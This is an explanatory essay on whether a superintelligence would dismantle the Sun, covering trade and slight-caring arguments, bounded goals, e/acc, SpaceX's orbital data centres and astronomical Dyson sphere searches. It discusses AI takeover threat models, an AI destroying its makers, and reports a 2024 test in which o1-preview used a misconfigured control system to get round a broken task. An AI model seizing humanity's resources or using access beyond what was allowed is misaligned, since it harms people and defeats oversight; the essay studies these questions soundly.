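Humans might offer a superintelligence something in trade for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs for buns cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But Ricardo compared trading only with not trading, not with taking the other country's land, and horses were still slaughtered for glue once cars could do their work. Critics answered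 that taking has drawbacks too, since people might fight back, and that Yudkowsky's essay never estimates them. His case against trade depends heavily on his expectation that a superintelligence will have technology that makes resistance hopeless.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care about humans very slightly, and Carl Shulman largely agrees with him. Very slight concern might be enough, because leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would take so little of the Sun's output. Suppose an AI devoted a trillionth of that output, about 4 × 10^14 watts, to what people want. That is about 450 times less than the gap would require, but nearly 20 times humanity's present energy use. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. If the AI later used 2 × 10^20 stars, a trillionth of its resources would be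 200 million suns.

Humans might still lose out to other things the AI cared about slightly. An AI with odd preferences about people might also not want for them what they want for themselves. Christiano's side has a fair answer to the first point, which is that people already exist, so the AI must decide what to do with them anyway, and they would be asking only to keep what they have.

An AI would give up more by sparing the Earth than by sparing the sunlight that reaches it. The Earth makes up about half the mass of the Sun's rocky planets, which would be the easiest to mine. An AI could build elsewhere, but it would probably lose time by leaving the Earth, its first industrial base, intact. If its resources would last a billion years, a year's delay would lose it about a billionth of them, twice what it would lose by sparing the sunlight. That is still very little, though the delay might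 matter more to an AI racing a rival.

Caution could also lead an AI to spare people. If it expected to meet other powerful agents, it might not want a reputation for destroying its makers. Bostrom adds in his 2012 paper that an AI might suspect it was in a simulation run by another superintelligence, which could change what it had reason to do. Yudkowsky does not answer these points in his essay, but he is right about his narrower claim that the size of the solar system protects nobody.

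### Could an AI be satisfied with less?

Even an AI with a goal it could finish might have a use for a star's energy. Bostrom considers one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the AI continues as long as checking doesn't use up anything else it values. The argument depends on that condition. If the designers gave the AI even a mild preference for using less energy, it would eventually stop, because another check would add too little certainty to justify the energy used.

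Yudkowsky doubts that such restraint would last. A lazy AI might find that building a hard-working successor takes the least effort. He also thinks that goals without limits in space, time or effort are simpler than goals with them. If training gives an AI a hundred different desires, perhaps more energy will always help satisfy at least one of them a little further, which is enough to make a Dyson sphere worth building.

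Yudkowsky's evidence comes from a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. He argues that companies train for this persistence because hard problems require it, and that they would replace an AI that was content with one solar panel in the woods. The commercial pressure is real, but the task in this test had a definite end, so the test doesn't show whether training also produces desires without one.

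Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the wider case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any laboratory or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone would die. They object to rushing, but not to going to the stars. Mindplex's review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, quotes a footnote in which they say that life from Earth, including superhuman AI minds, should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder".

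### Is capturing more energy a moral goal?

Effective accelerationists do want to rush. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, set out the movement's principles with pseudonymous co-authors in 2022. They start from a thermodynamic theory borrowed from the physicist Jeremy England, which holds that matter with energy flowing through it tends, under some conditions, to arrange itself so that it absorbs and dissipates more energy. They see life, markets and technology as continuations of this tendency. They conclude that people should help it along by building greater intelligence and capturing more energy, and they measure progress on the Kardashev scale.

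The conclusion does not follow from the physics, because a theory of what matter tends to do doesn't establish what people should value. People often have good reason to resist a natural tendency, such as the spread of a disease. Dissipation is also a poor measure of what e/acc supporters seem to care about. A sphere of black foil at 300 K that absorbed sunlight and radiated it again would raise the light's entropy about nineteenfold, and a sphere full of thinking machines at the same temperature would raise it by the same amount.

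Supporters could reply that they value intelligence, and that thermodynamics only explains why intelligent civilisations that use a lot of energy tend to outcompete others. This position is more sensible, but it rests on the moral claim that more intelligence makes the world better, which people can accept or reject without any physics. It also leaves open whether the minds that capture the Sun's output need to be human, or to care about humans.

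### Data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites as AI data centres. The FCC's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), quotes the company describing the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Google is working on a similar idea, Project Suncatcher, in which solar-powered satellites carrying AI chips would exchange data by light beams.

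The FCC approved part of SpaceX's plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the company must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half of the million by November 2038 and all of them by November 2040. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that four of the six proposed altitude bands, those above 600 kilometres, still need a debris plan. The American Astronomical Society and the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, have raised concerns about astronomy, collisions and the effect on the atmosphere of satellites burning up.

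The main attraction of putting solar panels in orbit is sunlight. In a suitable orbit, a panel is in sunlight almost all the time and receives about five times as much light over a year as one lying flat in a sunny desert. It also needs no land, grid connection or cooling water.

Cooling a satellite is hard because it has no air or water to carry heat away and must radiate all of it. Based on the figure in *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026), radiating a gigawatt at 300 K takes about a square kilometre of two-sided radiators. The solar panels, at 30% efficiency, would need about two and a half times that area. Radiators add weight and cost, but physics does not rule them out.

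Launch looks like the bigger obstacle. Canales (2026) reports in *Starmind* that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 flights a year of SpaceX's Starship rocket, which has reached orbit twice. SpaceX says it would need thousands. If Starship carried 100 tonnes on each of 145 flights a year until November 2040, a million satellites could weigh only about 200 kilograms each. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the satellites would measure 70–75 metres.

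Repair is another problem. On the ground, a technician can replace a failed chip, and an operator can install better chips every few years. In orbit, the operator may have to replace the whole satellite. If each satellite lasted five years, a fleet of a million would need 200,000 replacements a year. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work at Viasat, a competitor that petitioned the FCC over the plan, but that doesn't undermine his point about launches.

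Canales tests the plan against a build rate of 100 gigawatts a year. A hundred gigawatts is about 2.6 × 10^-16 of the Sun's output, so capacity would have to double another 52 times to reach a Dyson sphere. Only about 21 of those doublings could happen in the orbits SpaceX has proposed, because satellites that blocked all the sunlight reaching a sphere 1,000 kilometres above the ground, leaving the Earth dark, would collect just 6 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. The other 31 would have to take place around the Sun, with material from asteroids or other planets. Starmind might help to develop cheap launches and space-hardened computers, but it would not test the mining or self-copying factories that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan depends on.

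### How long would the climb take?

At the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury project, 52 doublings would take about 30 years. Nachtrieb and Smith start from today's economy instead. If energy use D grows at a steady rate r, it reaches the Sun's output L after a time

t = ln(L/D) / r

The logarithm comes to 30.6. At Kardashev's rate of 1% a year, reaching the Sun's whole output takes about 3,000 years. At the 2.1% average since 1964 it takes about 1,400, and at 15% about 200. The starting point hardly matters, since even a thousandfold error in D would shift the 200-year estimate by only 46 years.

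The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the growth rate, and 15% is a weak basis for it. That is how fast power demand from AI has grown recently, but AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and small industries can grow quickly for a while. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list things that could slow this growth, including energy prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company with an interest in moving industry into space.

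Their model also shows that such growth could not last long after energy use reached the Sun's full output. To keep energy use growing at 15% a year, a civilisation would have to take in new stars, and the radius of its territory would have to grow by 5% a year. Once the radius reached 20 light-years, the edge would have to move outward at the speed of light. That would happen only about 33 years after energy use matched the Sun's output.

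Garrett, an astronomer at Manchester, cites Nachtrieb and Smith and his own earlier model to support the claim that the climb could take centuries. But his model, in *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025), describes a general level of technology that doubles about every five years. It does not track power use, so it cannot by itself predict when a Dyson sphere would be built.

*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) compares such models with sixty years of energy data. A straight line fits the record very well, and on these data it is indistinguishable from an exponential curve whose growth rate is free to vary. If energy use kept growing along the straight line, it would take about 100,000 times the age of the universe to reach the Sun's output. Past energy use is therefore almost no guide to when, or whether, anyone will build a Dyson sphere.

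Critics of the imagery think it makes today's businesses seem grander than they are. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Files Federal Request To Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites* accused SpaceX of caring more about a science fiction fantasy than about cooling its computers. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker argues more broadly that technology billionaires present endless growth as humanity's destiny, that science does not support their promises, and that the promises distract from problems on Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith answer that the limits they describe may sound like science fiction but that engineers are quickly approaching them. They cite large rockets and progress in fusion, though neither is close to a self-copying factory.

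Others object to the goal itself. Taylor expects the Sun to be dismantled even if humans stay in charge, though she does not say that anyone should do it. Her critics reply that most people want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, and that a government that listened to them would leave the Sun alone. A civilisation could also collect only a small part of the Sun's light. A swarm that collected a thousandth of it would supply about 20 billion times humanity's present energy use, and its builders could position it so that it blocked none of the Earth's sunlight.

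## Have astronomers found any, and what does the absence say about AI?

Astronomers have searched for Dyson spheres since the 1980s and have not confirmed one. Most searches look for an infrared excess, meaning more infrared light than a star or galaxy and its known dust should give off. Dust warmed by starlight also produces an excess, and a thin disc of it can look exactly like a swarm of collectors if it has the same temperature and intercepts the same share of the light. Astronomers therefore find excesses easily and spend most of their effort ruling out natural causes.

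### Seven candidates from five million stars

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) began with about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years). It combined visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite with infrared ones from the 2MASS survey and the WISE satellite. About 320,000 of the stars had usable WISE detections at both 12 and 22 microns, where a Dyson sphere at 100 to 700 K would stand out. The team then produced 220,745 models of how 265 ordinary stars would look with spheres of various temperatures and covering fractions (the share of starlight intercepted). About 11,000 stars closely matched one of these models.

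Most of these matches had ordinary explanations. The team used a neural network to remove about half, which seemed to lie in glowing clouds of dust and gas. Young stars often have dusty discs, so the team also rejected stars that flickered or gave off the red light of hot hydrogen, both signs of youth. Requiring a clear infrared signal cut the list to 368, which the astronomers inspected by eye. In 328 cases, the star's image was blended with a neighbour's. Seven candidates remained, labelled A to G. All were red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, with apparent covering fractions of at most about 17%.

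A distant galaxy wrapped in dust can be almost invisible in ordinary light but bright in the infrared. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds apart at 22 microns (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If such a galaxy lies behind a star, its infrared light seems to come from the star.

Within months, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves, but galaxies with a black hole pulling in matter often do. Ren and his co-authors proposed that a rare type of these galaxies, the hot dust-obscured galaxy, explained all seven candidates.

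Their explanation has held up better than their calculation, which contains a unit error. They converted a published density of one such galaxy per 31 square degrees into 9 × 10^-6 per square arcsecond, but the correct unit is per square arcminute, so their density was 3,600 times too high. At the published density, only about 0.4 such galaxies in total should lie within 3.25 arcseconds of any of the 5 million stars. However, that density covers only bright galaxies of this type. Fainter ones are probably much more common, and other kinds of dusty galaxy can cause the same confusion.

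The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), which resolves much finer detail than WISE, settled the cases of candidates D and E. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, July 2026) presents the images. A Dyson sphere that matched the WISE data would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it and its star would appear as a single point. JWST instead showed a separate galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. The galaxies' spectra place both billions of light-years away. At 15 microns, star D supplies only about 2% of the combined light of the star and galaxy.

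Neither star showed an excess of its own at the wavelengths where the astronomers could measure it separately. They could do this for E only at 5.6 microns, because a bright part of the galaxy overlaps the star at longer wavelengths.

Suazo and colleagues had considered such alignments in 2024 and expected them to affect only a minority of the candidates. They put the chance at about 1.2 in 100,000 per star, but applied it only to stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. Some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them added light. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that applying this chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. Other filters would have caught many of these, but even a small fraction of 60 could account for the seven candidates.

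The project later added three weaker candidates, H, I and J. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked nine of the ten against older images and radio surveys. Its results, together with the JWST images and earlier radio work on G, leave the candidates as follows.

| Candidate | Evidence by July 2026 |
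|---|---|
| D, E | JWST images show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| G | Radio observations confirm a galaxy with a feeding black hole, over 5 arcseconds away |
| B, C | Strong evidence of a galaxy 3 to 4 arcseconds away |
| A | A radio source lines up with the star and is probably a galaxy |
| F, H, J | Weak or ambiguous signs of a galaxy |
| I | No clear sign of a galaxy |

The lack of evidence against candidate I is only weak evidence for a Dyson sphere, because the same archival check found no clear sign of a galaxy at candidate D either. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found in *Project Hephaistos* that all ten stars are otherwise normal adult red dwarfs, and they now consider background galaxies the leading explanation for the whole group.

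The star KIC 8462852, nicknamed Tabby's star after the astronomer Tabetha Boyajian, became famous because the Kepler space telescope recorded it losing up to about 22% of its light at irregular intervals. A planet the size of Jupiter would block less than 1%. In 2015, Wright and others suggested checking for a swarm of huge structures around the star. When it dimmed again in 2017, it lost more blue light than red. Fine dust would cause this, but solid panels would block all colours equally, so dust is the better explanation.

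### Searching whole galaxies

A civilisation that spread from star to star could change the light of its whole galaxy. In 2015 the Ĝ search, which Wright helped to start, published a survey of about 100,000 WISE sources. The astronomers used infrared colours to pick out suspicious galaxies. Dusty galaxies full of young stars have similar colours, so the astronomers could set limits only on galaxies where swarms blocked more than roughly 50–80% of the starlight.

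In the survey's successor, *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) studied far fewer galaxies in much more detail, observing 129 nearby galaxies at up to 24 wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the infrared. A swarm should remove as much energy from a galaxy's starlight as it adds in the infrared. The visible and ultraviolet light also show how much starlight the dust absorbs, and therefore how much infrared the dust should emit. Any infrared beyond that amount needs another source.

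To learn what they could detect, Curtis and colleagues made 11 copies of each galaxy's data and added artificial swarms at 300 K, with covering fractions from 0 to 50%, for a total of 1,419 tests. They detected half of the swarms with covering fractions of 4–5% in elliptical galaxies, which are mostly old and contain little dust. In spirals, the covering fraction had to be about 20% for them to detect half. They found no convincing evidence of a swarm in any of the 129 real galaxies.

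Finding nothing still sets a limit on how common swarms are. Suppose a fraction f of galaxies have one, and astronomers check N galaxies in which they would have noticed it. The chance that all N are empty is (1 − f)^N. The 95% limit is the value of f that brings this chance down to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, and N counts only the galaxies where the method would have worked. At a covering fraction of 25%, Curtis and colleagues recovered the artificial swarm in 112 of the 129 galaxies, so the upper limit on the share of galaxies with such swarms is 2.6%. The limit rises to 10.1% at a covering fraction of 10%, where they recovered 28, and to 14.6% at 5%, where they recovered 19.

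A limit of 2.6% would still allow more than 100 million such galaxies among the 4.1 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg put within reach of their fastest probes. The 129 galaxies also may not represent galaxies in general, because they come from an atlas of nearby examples of many types.

A larger study by Huang and colleagues, also from 2026, used about 20,000 galaxies and gave covering fractions below 1.7–2.9%. Curtis and colleagues object that it compared a typical limit on infrared light with the Milky Way's luminosity instead of measuring each galaxy's own covering fraction. The study also left out galaxies whose colours suggested a feeding black hole or a burst of star formation, and a galaxy full of swarms might have the same colours.

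Feeding black holes are the hardest natural source to rule out. The nearby galaxy M77 has one surrounded by warm dust, and the model with a swarm gave the galaxy an apparent covering fraction of 18%. When the astronomers excluded the galaxy's centre, the fraction fell to 10%, with an uncertainty large enough to include zero. A civilisation spread through M77 should have produced infrared light across the whole disc.

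### What the searches miss

Even if all the Hephaistos candidates are galaxies, astronomers can't use the 3/N rule to conclude that fewer than one star in 1.7 million has a Dyson sphere, because nobody has measured how many real spheres the project's filters would have rejected. A complete sphere would hide its star from Gaia and never enter the sample. A real sphere in front of a distant galaxy would look like a blend and be rejected. The project's earlier study, from 2022, covered over 100 million stars, and its strongest limit was about one in 100,000.

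The searches have a bigger gap in temperature. Most can detect structures at roughly 100 to 600 K, but efficient computers might run much colder. Garrett proposes looking for sparse swarms of computers at 5 to 28 K, which he calls Slysh haloes after the Soviet astronomer who argued for cold Dyson spheres in 1985. A halo around the Sun would sit at about 100 to 3,000 times the Earth's distance, and one around a red dwarf would be much closer in. It would block almost none of the star's light and would emit its waste heat mainly in the far infrared and at submillimetre wavelengths, which lie between infrared and radio.

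Such a swarm need not be faint, because a cooler swarm emits the same power from a larger surface and at longer wavelengths. Astronomers have already surveyed nearby stars for cold dust at these wavelengths. Garrett calculates that their data could reveal haloes emitting about 10^20 watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output but about 5 million times humanity's energy use. The main difficulty is again natural dust, but small grains radiate poorly at wavelengths longer than themselves, so their light should fade faster towards long wavelengths than the light from large panels.

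Wright's calculations favour small, warm spheres over large, cold ones, which need much more material for little extra computing. Garrett accepts the calculations but argues that a long-lived civilisation might run short of energy before material, especially if it could make thin films from comets and asteroids. Nobody knows which shortage would matter more. Astronomers have already searched for warm spheres, so looking for cold ones, as Garrett proposes, is a sensible next step even if Wright is probably right.

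In the one large search for very cold swarms, Brian Lacki looked in 2016 for galaxies hidden completely behind structures barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background, and found none among roughly 3 million. That result does not rule out cold swarms around only some of a galaxy's stars.

### Is AI the Great Filter?

Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Milky Way 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from similar reasoning that we are alone. Vidal and colleagues reply that people have barely looked for alien probes. That is a good reply about small probes in the solar system, but a weaker one about civilisations that use a large share of their galaxy's starlight, because they would be much harder to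 overlook.

In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to become a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The filter might be behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours usually fail before they spread.

Garrett suggested in a 2024 paper that AI could be the Great Filter that makes advanced civilisations rare. Civilisations might develop superintelligence before they had settled other planets, leaving them nowhere to survive if it went wrong. He estimated that they might typically last less than 200 years after becoming technological.

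Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, pointed out a problem with this kind of argument in a 2010 blog post, *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. An AI that destroyed its makers could then expand in their place, and its Dyson spheres would be as visible as theirs. To explain an empty sky, the AI would have to destroy its makers and then stop, or expand in a way we can't see. It might break down without its makers to maintain it, or they might use AI to make weapons that killed them all and left no working AI behind. The instrumental convergence argument makes a capable AI with goals of its own seem less likely to stop.

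The lack of detections is therefore evidence against a universe full of AIs that expand visibly, but it is much weaker evidence about what an AI built on Earth would do. If every galaxy had produced one superintelligence, at most 2.6% of them could have captured a quarter of their galaxy's starlight with warm swarms. But if only one galaxy in a thousand had produced one, every one of those superintelligences could have done this, and Curtis and colleagues would still have had an 89% chance of finding nothing.

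### Weighing the explanations

We can compare the possible explanations using Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's probability before the search by the chance of finding nothing if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the example below, five hypotheses start out equally likely. The fifth is that 1% of galaxies have warm swarms with a covering fraction of 25%, in which case the chance of finding none in 112 galaxies is 0.99^112, or about 32%.

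| Hypothesis | What it could mean for AI | Before | Chance of finding nothing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | Hardly anyone builds it | 20% | about 100% | 23% |
| They die early | It destroys its makers and stops | 20% | about 100% | 23% |
| They do not expand | It stays near home | 20% | about 100% | 23% |
| They expand unseen | It runs cold, or waits | 20% | about 100% | 23% |
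| They expand visibly | It builds warm Dyson spheres | 20% | 32% | 7.5% |

The first four hypotheses become more likely by the same factor, because each predicts that we would find no visible swarms. Someone who thinks civilisations usually die early needs other evidence for that, and further evidence to blame AI rather than, say, nuclear war. The result also depends on how common we assume visible swarms to be. If they were in 10% of galaxies, the chance of finding none would be about 7 in a million, and the fifth hypothesis would be almost ruled out.

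The equal starting probabilities are only illustrative. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that we should have taken the possibility of being alone seriously from the start. Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of planets where life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor hides how uncertain the answer is.

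"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example that multiplies nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to estimate the number of civilisations per star. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy seems practically impossible. Drawing the factors at random gives the same average, but about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty.

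Using ranges based on the scientific literature, Sandberg and his co-authors estimate a 53–99.6% probability that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 39–85% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. These figures depend heavily on how uncertain we should be about the origin of life, which we know has happened only on Earth. But their main point does not depend on the exact figures. If we were always fairly likely to be alone, the empty sky needs no special explanation, whether AI or anything else.

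### Expanders we could not yet see

Civilisations that expand visibly might also exist, but we may not have had time to see them yet. Hanson and three co-authors set out this possibility in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In their grabby-aliens model, a few civilisations expand quickly, change the regions they take over, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Any new civilisation must therefore evolve in a region that the expanders have not reached.

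If the expanders move nearly as fast as light, they arrive soon after they become visible. If one starts a billion light-years away and travels at 90% of the speed of light, its first light reaches us after a billion years and its probes about 110 million years later, ignoring the expansion of space. At half the speed of light, we would have a billion years' warning. We exist and see no expanders, which is more likely under the model if they travel fast. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that they already fill 40–50% of the universe and that we might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

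The grabby aliens model starts from the idea that humans have appeared surprisingly early. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most chances for life seem to lie in the future, unless expanding civilizations soon occupy the empty places where it could arise. If planets around small stars are poor homes for life, our timing is less surprising and the argument for grabby aliens is weaker.

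The model also implies that the galaxy searches are weaker evidence than the 3/N rule suggests, because the rule treats each galaxy as a separate chance to find a swarm. In the model, each expander eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so neighbouring galaxies would usually all be reached or all be missed. The 129 galaxies that Curtis and colleagues examined could all lie in one region that nobody has reached, in which case they would provide little more evidence than a single galaxy.
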